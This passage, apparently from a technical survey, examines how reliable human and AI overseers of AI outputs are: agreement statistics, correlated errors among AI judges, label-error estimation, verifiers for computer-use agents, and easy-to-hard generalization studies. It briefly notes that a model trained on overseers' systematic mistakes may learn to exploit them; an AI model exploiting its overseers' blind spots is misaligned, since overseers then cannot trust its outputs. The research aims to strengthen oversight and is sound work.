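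A written paper and its Lean code can also differ. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem. If so, the code supports the theorem but not the paper's argument, and a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper still has to check that step.

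Results without Lean code need ordinary review. *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (Infobae, 2026), drawing on the site Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts after one day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. An overseer who checked only the new steps in those two could have accepted them, so the evidence for a result has to include the earlier results it builds on.

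Lean coverage also varied between fields. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory and thought seven were relevant, but only one of those seven had a Lean proof. An overseer that accepted only results with Lean code would almost never accept a false result, provided the formal statements were right. But it would reject about 58% of the main results in the collection, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or repairable.

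## What does agreement among overseers show?

An experimenter can measure agreement among overseers even when nobody knows which answers are right, so it is often the only measurement available for answers that are hard to supervise. If overseers disagree, at least one of them is wrong or they are using different criteria, but we learn less when they agree, because they can agree on a mistake.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

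Raw agreement is the share of answers on which two overseers give the same verdict. Suppose two overseers each accept 90 of 100 answers and agree on 84, with both accepting 82 and both rejecting 2. Their 84% agreement is only slightly higher than the 82% expected if each had accepted 90 answers at random. In that case, both would accept an answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would reject it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

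Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. It is so low because the overseers hardly agree on which answers are wrong. Each rejects 10 answers, but only 2 of these are the same. If each overseer instead accepted 50 answers and they still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

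Good overseers can also have a low kappa when nearly all items have the same true label, as Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. Suppose two overseers each judge 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of answers, whatever the share of right answers. Kappa is 0.64 if half of the answers are right, but only 0.25 if 95% are. Kappas are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different shares of right answers, and researchers should also report the raw agreement and the acceptance rates.

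Raw agreement and kappa should also come from the same items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI judges with human experts on MT-Bench, where the judge decides which of two chatbot replies is better or declares a tie. Judges with a raw agreement of about 85% had a kappa of about 0.5. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap, because the raw figure, unlike kappa, leaves out every comparison that the human expert called a tie. If there were only two verdicts and they were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.7.

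Kappa compares two overseers who sort answers into categories. Krippendorff's alpha is needed if there are more overseers, if some of them skip answers, or if they give ratings instead of verdicts. Alpha is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that a 4 against a 5 counts for less than a 1 against a 5. For two overseers who accept or reject every answer, alpha and kappa are nearly the same.

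### Four causes of disagreement

Overseers may disagree because the judgment is hard. One of them finds the gap in a long proof, and the other misses it.

Overseers may also disagree because the question is ambiguous. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking where NeurIPS 2025 takes place. The conference had a secondary venue in Mexico City, and it is unclear whether the answer has to include it.

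Overseers who agree on the facts can still give different verdicts if their standards differ. If a user asks an AI agent to book a restaurant table through Resy and it books one through OpenTable, one overseer may accept the result because the user has a table, while another may reject it because the agent ignored an instruction.

Finally, an overseer may be careless and click through the answers without reading them.

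*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers should not discard disagreement as noise, since several answers may be plausible. But a low kappa alone does not show why overseers disagreed. To investigate, an experimenter can ask the same people to recheck their verdicts after a delay, ask them for written reasons, or have an adjudicator decide the disputed cases.

| Cause | What a follow-up is likely to find | What helps |
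|---|---|---|
| Hard judgment | One overseer's reasons mention something the other missed, or the same person wavers when rechecking | Better evidence, more time or a more skilled overseer |
| Ambiguous question | Each overseer keeps their verdict, and their reasons answer different questions | Rewriting the question |
| Differing standards | The reasons cite the same facts but differ on whether they matter | A shared rule |
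| Carelessness | The overseer has no specific reason and quickly changes the verdict on a recheck | Replacing the overseer or repeating the work |

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people read 500 pairs of statements and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without being shown who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if the people who had chosen it no longer endorsed any of their explanations for it.

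In one pair, the first statement was that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that inserts can cost as much as $5. One person had labelled this an implication and later rejected their own explanation. Two others had written that the first statement gives no maximum price, and everyone accepted this.

By this standard, 37.6% of the 500 pairs had at least one error. Removing the labels that participants withdrew raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels that the other participants endorsed raised it to 0.69, although agreement is bound to rise when researchers drop the labels that others reject. Participants read each other's explanations before they rechecked their own, so some may have changed their minds because of a good argument rather than because they noticed a slip. Even after the withdrawals, the pairs averaged 1.5 labels each, which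 suggests that much of the remaining disagreement was legitimate.

Carelessness can also appear as a pattern across many verdicts. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines labels for the tone of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" in every batch, because indirect criticism can read like a statement of fact. In later batches, they began to confuse all the labels with one another. The paper attributes this to causes such as labelling without paying attention, since more ambiguous texts would not make every label harder to tell apart at the same time.

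Adjudication often shows that reviewers disagreed about the instructions. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers labelled 32 recordings of AI agents repairing software. Many of their disagreements about the stages of the work were over whether to write "not observed" or "unknown". Adjudication covered 110 fields where the labels differed and changed only 17 of the first reviewer's labels.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

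The rate at which two overseers disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate. If every answer is either right or wrong, one of them must be mistaken whenever they disagree, so two overseers who disagree on 16% of answers have an average error rate of at least 8%. Their actual error rate could be much higher, because both could be wrong about the 84% of answers they agree on.

Suppose three overseers are each right 70% of the time and decide by majority. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. If they share all their errors, they always vote alike, and the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single overseer.

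The overseers who share their errors have a kappa of 1, so they look far better than the independent overseers when judged by agreement. Any two independent overseers agree only 58% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.16 if each accepts half of the answers.

An overseer's agreement with itself can be misleading too, because rechecking by the same overseer can expose carelessness but not a stable bias. Norman and colleagues found that the model Qwen 3 8B nearly always repeated its verdict when it judged the same pair of replies again, partly because they had turned off most of the randomness in its output. But it also favoured one position, choosing the reply there about 69% of the time even though the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

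### AI overseers that share errors

AI models often make the same mistakes, perhaps because developers train them on similar data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. As in Zhou and colleagues' study, mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the shared errors.

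These shared errors affect how models rate one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, models less accurate than the grading model received inflated scores, especially if they came from the same company.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss of information as a smaller number of independent judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about

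n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five small open models by giving each model two different sets of instructions. The judges chose the better of two responses, and their errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth only 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. These models made so few errors that a handful of mistaken reference labels could have raised the correlation noticeably.

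The formula describes how much the average vote varies by chance, so it does not predict how accurate a majority will be. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

Shared errors also make the results of statistical tests look too certain. In one comparison by Hossain and colleagues, ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of responses. The difference between the two sets of responses was statistically significant when the researchers treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but not when they treated each pair as one observation.

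A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models lowered the vote's accuracy, and those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the votes do not show which one.

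Overseers probably share errors if they agree with each other more than with the reference labels. Two overseers who are each right 80% of the time and err independently agree on only 68% of yes-or-no questions (0.8² + 0.2²). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. Shared training is one possible cause, but the paper also mentions unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters, so some of the labels may be wrong.

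### Estimating error rates without reference labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each overseer's error rates when nobody knows the true labels. They developed the method for medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history. It also applies to overseers who accept or reject answers.

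1. Give each answer a provisional probability of being right, such as the share of overseers who accepted it.
2. Average these probabilities to estimate p, the share of right answers.
3. Estimate each overseer's true positive rate (TPR) and false acceptance rate (FAR). An answer with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a right answer and 0.2 of a wrong one.
4. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is right.
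5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 4, R is p multiplied by the TPR of each overseer who accepted the answer and by (1 − TPR) for each overseer who rejected it. W is (1 − p) multiplied by the FAR of each overseer who accepted the answer and by (1 − FAR) for each overseer who rejected it. The probability that the answer is right is R / (R + W).

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example of step 4 in which the method's result contradicts the majority. Applied to verdicts on answers, their example has three overseers judging one answer from a set in which 20% are right.

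| Overseer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdict on this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Accept |
| B | 65% | 30% | Accept |
| C | 90% | 20% | Reject |

R = 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

W = 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Overseers A and B accepted the answer, and C rejected it. The probability that the answer is right is only 11%, because wrong answers are common, A and B often accept them, and C seldom rejects a right one.

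It may seem surprising that anyone can estimate error rates without knowing a single true label. The information comes from how often the overseers agree with one another. Suppose that overseers X, Y and Z err independently, and that each errs equally often on right and wrong answers. If X is right a share x of the time and Y a share y, their agreement satisfies

2 · agreement − 1 = (2x − 1)(2y − 1).

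If X and Y agree on 74% of answers, X and Z on 66%, and Y and Z on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve X and dividing by the third gives (2x − 1)² = 0.64, so X is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Y and 70% for Z.

The square root could also be negative. X, Y and Z would then be right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, but they would agree exactly as often. The method therefore has to assume that most overseers do better than chance. *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives a version that skips step 1 and builds in this assumption by starting with random error rates below 50%.

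### How a shared misconception defeats the method

The multiplication in step 4 is valid only if the overseers' errors are independent, meaning that once we know whether an answer is right, knowing one overseer's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) points out that this assumption often fails for AI judges because they share training data, designs and instructions.

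Suppose X and Y have the same misconceptions, so they always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time. Z errs independently and is right 90% of the time. X and Y agree on 100% of answers, and each agrees with Z on 66%. The calculation above then gives estimated accuracies of 100% for X and Y and 66% for Z. The method therefore adopts the verdicts of X and Y as its labels with complete confidence, and these are right 70% of the time. Using Z's verdicts alone would have given labels that were right 90% of the time.

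Adding overseers does not necessarily reduce errors. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method for combining votes that assumes judges err independently can keep making a constant share of errors however many judges vote. Their method also estimates which judges tend to vote together, and it did better than the classical methods on three real datasets. But votes can't reveal a misconception that every overseer shares, so agreement can't replace testing overseers on items with known answers.

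### Verifiers for computer-using agents

Rosset and colleagues' study shows how agreement figures can mislead. A computer-using agent clicks and types on websites to carry out a task, such as finding the cheapest product that meets certain conditions. The overseer receives a record of the run, often with dozens of screenshots, and judges whether the agent succeeded. Rosset and colleagues built an AI overseer, the Universal Verifier, that writes criteria before it sees the run, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each one. They compared it with two earlier AI overseers on 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 106 runs labelled by outside annotators.

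| Overseer | Kappa (140 runs) | Wrong accepted | Right rejected | Kappa (106 runs) | Wrong accepted | Right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa in both sets, mainly because it accepts few failed runs. It still rejects nearly a third of the successful ones. A higher kappa doesn't always mean a lower false acceptance rate. Switching WebJudge to a newer model, GPT-5.2, lowered its kappa on the 140 runs from 0.44 to 0.33, but also reduced the share of failed runs it accepted from 22% to 7%. A developer who mainly wants to avoid training on failed runs labeled as successes might prefer the version with the lower kappa.

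Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For the 106 runs, they compare its kappa of 0.58 with kappas of 0.53 to 0.57 between two annotators. However, the 0.58 measures agreement with verdicts the annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. The verifier's kappa with their earlier verdicts was only 0.39, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the annotators' later verdicts were better.

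The annotators changed 34 verdicts, about one in six, and 31 of these changes were from success to failure. At least some of the changes were real corrections, because one annotator's written reasons point to mistakes that anyone can check. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, but the search results showed a cheaper one than the one it chose. In another, the agent listed parcel shop services that did not appear in any screenshot. In other cases, the annotators may have deferred to the verifier, as people did with AI verdicts in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

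After these changes, raw agreement between the annotators rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, while kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Kappa fell because both annotators now judged more runs to be failures, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to about 63%.

Rosset and colleagues also re-examined labels from AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection of 1,302 runs on which annotators had agreed 89.3% of the time. An expert looked at 30 runs that the annotators had marked successful and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a screenshot from a mobile phone.

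The resulting 27% is the share of accepted runs that were wrong, although Rosset and colleagues call it a false positive rate. With only 30 runs, the true share could plausibly be from 14% to 44%. A single expert made the new judgments under the team's own guidelines, so some of the 8 cases may reflect different standards rather than mistakes.

Agreement can be high despite this many wrong labels because successful runs were rare. Of the runs that the agent finished within its step limit, annotators had marked 312 as successes. If 27% of those were wrong, that would be about 83 runs, or 6% of the whole collection. But a developer who trained only on the runs marked as successes would still have a wrong label on roughly one in four.

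### Claims that reviewers leave undecided

Overseers can also agree that they don't know. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI system of the same name that checks the claims in research papers against the literature, the derivations and the code. For the test, two annotators independently labelled 500 claims as "Supported", "Flawed", "Questioned" or "Unverified", the last meaning that the available evidence is not sufficient for any of the other labels. They agreed on 82.6% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.757, and a third annotator settled the disagreements. The kappa is high because the four labels were used fairly evenly, so the annotators would have agreed by chance on only about 28% of the claims.

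In a separate experiment, ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience assessed claims in 36 papers before seeing any AI output. They left 53.6% of their claims unverified. When a student and FactReview identified the same claim, they gave it the same label 61.5% of the time. Of the claims that students left unverified, FactReview also left 31.2% unverified and reached a verdict on the rest.

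These figures don't show how often the students and FactReview contradicted each other. A student who writes "Unverified" where FactReview writes "Flawed" disagrees with it, but has not endorsed the claim. Shared uncertainty can also inflate agreement. If two reviewers leave the same half of the claims unverified and agree on half of the rest, their overall agreement is 75%, but they agree on only 50% of the claims they decided. Yue and colleagues separately report the share of claims that students left unverified, so readers can see that more than half of the students' labels were not verdicts on whether a claim was right.

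## How can data be divided by supervision difficulty for easy-to-hard studies?

Researchers study easy-to-hard generalization by training a model on an "easy" group of questions, testing it on a "hard" group and measuring how much of the benefit of training carries over. They use questions with known answers to imitate ones that nobody can check. This works best if overseers label the easy group reliably and the hard group unreliably, but most researchers have instead grouped questions by how hard they are to answer.

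### Seven measures of hardness

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, set out to define hard data by how well people can label it. In their four datasets, a question's label is its correct answer, so labelling a question from scratch means solving it. Solving difficulty is therefore a reasonable stand-in for labelling difficulty when people write the answers themselves, but it may not be when they judge answers written by a model.

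They used six human measures and one based on models, though no dataset had all seven:

- the school grade at which a student could typically answer the question
- an expert's rating of its difficulty
- the kind of thinking it requires, from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument
- the number of words in the question
- the number of characters in the answer
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution
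- how little probability smaller language models gave to the right answer

In ARC, a set of school science questions, questions from grades 3 to 5 counted as easy and those from grade 8 as hard. In GSM8k, a set of arithmetic word problems, problems that took two or three steps to solve counted as easy and those that took six to eleven as hard. The difficulty measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a question could be hard by one measure and easy by another.

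Hase and colleagues summarised their results as the supervision gap recovered:

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised).

Each term is a model's accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy questions, hard questions or none. If a model gets 50% right without training, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, easy training recovers 80% of the gap.

The main model was Llama-2-70B, which is long outdated. In the main experiments, "training" meant putting eight or ten solved questions in the model's prompt. The model recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap in all six comparisons, but some figures are very uncertain. The figure was 96%, plus or minus 10 points, for ARC questions divided by grade. It was 97%, plus or minus 59 points, for high school and college science questions from the MMLU benchmark, and 72%, plus or minus 93 points, for trivia questions divided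 by reasoning steps.

The uncertainty is large partly because the formula divides by a small number. Ten solved examples raised the model's accuracy on the MMLU questions only from 48.3% to 56.8%, so an error of a few points in any of the three accuracies can greatly change the ratio.

Easy training also helped less when the training and test questions differed more in difficulty. With 8th-grade questions in the prompt, the model recovered 74% of the performance gap on college questions, and with 3rd-grade questions it recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues suspect that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has instead of teaching it new skills. If so, the results provide little evidence about questions that require knowledge the model lacks.

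### Costlier and noisier labels

Hase and colleagues also tested what happens when hard questions cost more to label or are mislabeled more often. In one experiment, a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one. For the same total cost, training on easy questions more often than not gave better results on hard test questions than training on hard ones. In another, they made hard labels wrong twice as often as easy ones. On the MMLU questions, training on easy questions was better once the error rates reached 10% for easy labels and 20% for hard ones.

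These experiments come closest to dividing data by supervision difficulty, but the researchers assumed both the cost ratio and the error ratio. They supported the cost ratio by noting that the dataset has 1,143 high school questions and 603 college ones. Those counts don't measure how long the questions took to label. For the error ratio, they cited estimates that experts answer about 90% of MMLU questions correctly and at most 72% of the questions in a harder graduate-level set. Those estimates measure how often experts solve questions, and people who judge a proposed answer with the sources in front of them might make far fewer errors, or more if the answer is persuasive.

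### Competition levels and easy-trained evaluators

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, split the MATH dataset of competition problems using its five difficulty levels. They trained on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 and used only the questions from levels 4 and 5. They trained an evaluator, a model that scores solutions, on the easy problems and had it score solutions to the hard ones. They used the scores to choose among many solutions or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

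A model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test set covering all levels, with 1,024 solutions to choose from per problem. Selecting answers by the evaluator's scores beat a plain majority vote most clearly on hard problems, so Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than solvers do.

The results of reinforcement learning are less clear. The best small model's score rose from 28.8% to 34.0% on the whole test set, but most of the gain was on easy problems (44.1% to 53.8%). On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which is about three more problems solved out of roughly 260, judging by the scores. With another training method, adding the hard questions to the training lowered the score on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

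The competition levels in MATH describe how hard a problem is to solve. Most of the problems have a short final answer, so an overseer with the answer key can check a level 5 answer about as quickly as a level 1 answer. Sun and colleagues withheld the labels for the hard problems to imitate problems that nobody can label.

They also assumed that human labels on easy problems are good. One of their training sets was PRM800K, in which people judged the individual steps of solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of its labels are wrong. This figure covers all levels, and the easy problems may have fewer errors, but a low competition level does not guarantee a reliable label.

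In a newer experiment with the same split, training on easy data worked better. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0% of level 4 problems after reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3, compared with 24.9% after training on all levels. Training on a random subset the same size as the easy set gave worse results than training on the full set, so the improvement didn't come from shorter training.

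### Difficulty estimated from thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how many models answer a question correctly. They collected published results for six datasets, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset, and fitted the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for school tests:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

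Here θ is the answering model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the difficulty, and a 12% chance when the difficulty is 2 units higher than its ability.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. The models improved mostly on groups of similar difficulty to the training group. Gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, training on the easiest tenth helped with neighbouring groups but not with the harder half.

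They think earlier researchers overestimated generalization because human measures of difficulty do not separate what is easy and hard for models. The highest correlation between their difficulty estimates and a human measure was 0.56, for answer length in MATH. In MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier (a correlation of −0.28). Their estimates placed a 3rd-grade question about the effect of pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving in the hardest tenth of ARC, and a college question about which class an enzyme belongs to in the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro.

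The disagreement with Hase and colleagues is smaller than it seems because the two teams made different comparisons. Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before training, while Hase and colleagues compared training on easy data with training on hard data. If no training helps much, the first comparison shows weak generalization, but the second can still give a ratio near 100%. This may have happened with ARC, where Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any group.

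The labels "easy" and "hard" also cover different ranges of difficulty in different studies. Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 problems from MATH, so even their easiest tenth would fall in Sun and colleagues' hard group.

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best training difficulty rises with the number of training examples. Its explanation is that hard examples require larger changes to the model, which generalize poorly when there are few examples, while very easy examples differ too much from the test questions. Hase and colleagues used at most 320 training examples, whereas Kordi and colleagues' groups ranged from about 76 to 1,203.

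### Wrong answer keys can look like hard questions

Errors in the reference labels also distort a difficulty measure based on success rates. If the answer key is wrong, the experimenter counts capable models' correct answers as failures. The Rasch model describes each question by a single number, its difficulty, so it can only rate such a question as very hard.

Kordi and colleagues tried a fuller model in which even the best solver can have a low chance of success. They rejected it because it placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale. Rejecting it was reasonable if those questions really were hard, but the Rasch model also places questions with wrong answer keys in the hardest group.

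Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the fuller model to find questions with wrong answer keys. The method assumes that stronger models match a correct key more often than weaker models do, however hard the question, and match a wrong key less often. For each question, they fitted one curve assuming that a perfect solver always matches the key and another assuming that it never does, then compared the fits.

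Land and Bikel applied this method to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. A panel of strong AI models judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong label, leaving aside questions without a single best answer. Misconceptions common to many models could therefore have affected both the flags and the review. Land and Bikel also note that a question too hard for every tested model can look the same as one with a wrong answer key.

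*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a related check that flags a question if models that do well on the rest of the benchmark are no more likely than weaker models to get it right. Experimenters can use either method to choose which questions in the hard group to recheck by hand before using that group as a test set.

### Which measures concern labelling?

| Measure | What it mainly describes |
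|---|---|
| School grade, expert rating, kind of thinking, competition level | How hard people find the question to answer |
| Length of the question or answer | Reading and writing, and only loosely the difficulty of solving or checking |
| Number of reasoning steps | How long a solution is, and how much there is to check if the overseer sees every step |
| Smaller models' probability for the right answer, Rasch difficulty | How hard models find the question to answer, plus errors in the answer key |
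| Hase and colleagues' cost and error ratios | How hard the question is to label, but with assumed numbers |

None of these measures records how often overseers misjudge answers, and asking overseers how hard an item was does not solve the problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared AI models' difficulty ratings with their labelling errors and found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.31. One model placed all 250 items at the two lowest difficulty levels.

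### Four groups of questions

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions and knows both difficulties for each.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to solve | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Hard to solve | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

Overseers give a wrong label to 30% of the hard-to-check questions and to 2% of the others. If the researcher trains on the 600 questions that are easy to solve, the number of wrong labels is

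480 × 0.02 + 120 × 0.30 = 45.6,

or 7.6%. If the researcher trains on the 640 questions that are easy to check, there are 12.8 wrong labels, or 2%. The second training set is slightly larger and has less than a third as many errors.

Models can often tolerate this many errors if they are random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which one model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, and 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed with 30% reversed. Overseers' mistakes on hard-to-check questions are also unlikely to be random, so a model may learn to exploit them.

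Errors in the test set are a bigger problem. Suppose the researcher tests the model on the 400 questions that are hard to solve and grades it with the overseers' labels. About 75 of those labels, or 19%, are wrong. A perfect model would score 81%, and a model that had learned to repeat the overseers' mistakes would score higher.

A quarter of the questions in the easy-to-check group are hard to solve. If a model trained on this group does better, the reason might be practice on hard problems as well as cleaner labels. The researcher can separate these effects by training on sets of equal size.

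| Training set of 480 questions | Hard to solve | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| A: all easy to solve and easy to check | 0% | 2% |
| B: 320 from A and the 160 that are hard to solve but easy to check | 33% | 2% |
| C: 360 from A and the 120 that are easy to solve but hard to check | 0% | 9% |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of solving difficulty, and comparing A with C shows the effect of including questions that are hard to check. Training another model on C with corrected labels shows how much of the second effect comes from the wrong labels rather than from the questions.

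### A measurement protocol

To sort real questions into these four groups, researchers need to combine the measurements from the earlier sections. They have to start with questions whose right answers they can establish.

1. Choose several solvers of different skill and record their exact versions. Collect the same number of right and wrong answers to each question, such as two of each. If the solvers never get a question wrong, plant errors in right answers and mark these answers as altered.
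2. State who the overseers are, for example "graduate students in the subject with two hours of training" or a named model with fixed instructions. Recruit several overseers from this population.
3. Choose the time budgets and evidence conditions, and assign overseers to them at random. If overseers chose for themselves, the more careful ones might take more time and ask for more sources, which would make time and sources look more useful than they are.
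4. Hide known-answer items among the rest, with verdicts that are more certain than the ordinary reference labels. If overseers do well on these items but often disagree with the reference labels on similar ordinary items, the reference labels need rechecking.
5. Have several overseers judge each answer, and have some of them judge the same answer again after a delay.
6. Set limits on both error rates before looking at the results.
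7. Sort the questions into groups and check the groups' error rates with new judgments.
8. Have other people establish the reference labels for the hard test set.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) explain why repeated judgments are useful. They split labelling errors into three parts: the difficulty of the item, stable differences between people, and lapses by one person on one occasion. If only one overseer judges each answer, a question may seem hard just because it went to a weak overseer. Judgments by several overseers separate the item's difficulty from differences between people. When the same overseer judges an answer twice, the experimenter can also distinguish a lapse from a lasting misunderstanding. In one of the paper's examples, a person without medical knowledge twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk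 of fractures, while a person with such knowledge accepts it both times.

For 1,000 questions with four answers each and three overseers per answer, the experimenter needs 12,000 judgments, or 1,000 hours at five minutes each. Testing every answer under each combination of two time budgets and two evidence conditions would quadruple the number of judgments. The experimenter can reduce the work by testing all the questions under the combination that the developer would use for labelling, and only a random 100 of them under the other three. If the checks still average five minutes, the extra tests add 300 hours.

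The limits might be 5% for false acceptances and 10% for false rejections, with a stricter limit on false acceptances for questions that solvers usually get wrong.

If overseers make six judgments of a question's wrong answers, one mistake gives a false acceptance rate of 17%. It is therefore better to apply the limits to groups of similar questions, such as short calculations in one subject, or to use a statistical model that estimates each question's error rates partly from similar questions.

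The people who assign the reference labels for the test set should not see the overseers' verdicts. They also need more time, better evidence or more expertise than the overseers, because otherwise they may make the same mistakes. Labelling this way is slow. Pandit and colleagues gave their mathematicians official solutions and used three rounds of review, and labelling 200 proofs took more than 500 hours. At that rate, labelling one proof for each of the 360 hard-to-check questions in the example would take about 900 hours.

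The trained model will also produce new answers to the test questions. The experimenter can compare numerical answers with the reference answers, but experts have to grade proofs or essays again for every model in the study.

### One number or several?

A developer with a fixed budget might prefer a single number, such as the least overseer time needed per label to keep the share of wrong labels below a target. This puts error rates, time and evidence on one scale. Suppose the target is 2% and each check takes five minutes. If one overseer is enough for an easy-to-check question, its label takes five minutes. If each overseer is wrong 30% of the time on a hard-to-check question and their errors are independent, a majority vote needs 25 overseers to get below 2%. That label takes 125 minutes, as long as 25 easy ones.

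Answers that take the same total time to check can differ in important ways. A total of 125 minutes could describe 25 voters or one specialist who takes about two hours, and better evidence might help the specialist but not the voters. If the voters share a misconception, adding more of them will not reach the target.

The right target also depends on the budget. Mallen and Belrose (*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, 2024) trained a model on expensive correct labels and on weak-model labels that cost a tenth as much. The best mix changed with the budget, which they measured by how many expensive labels it could buy.

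| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

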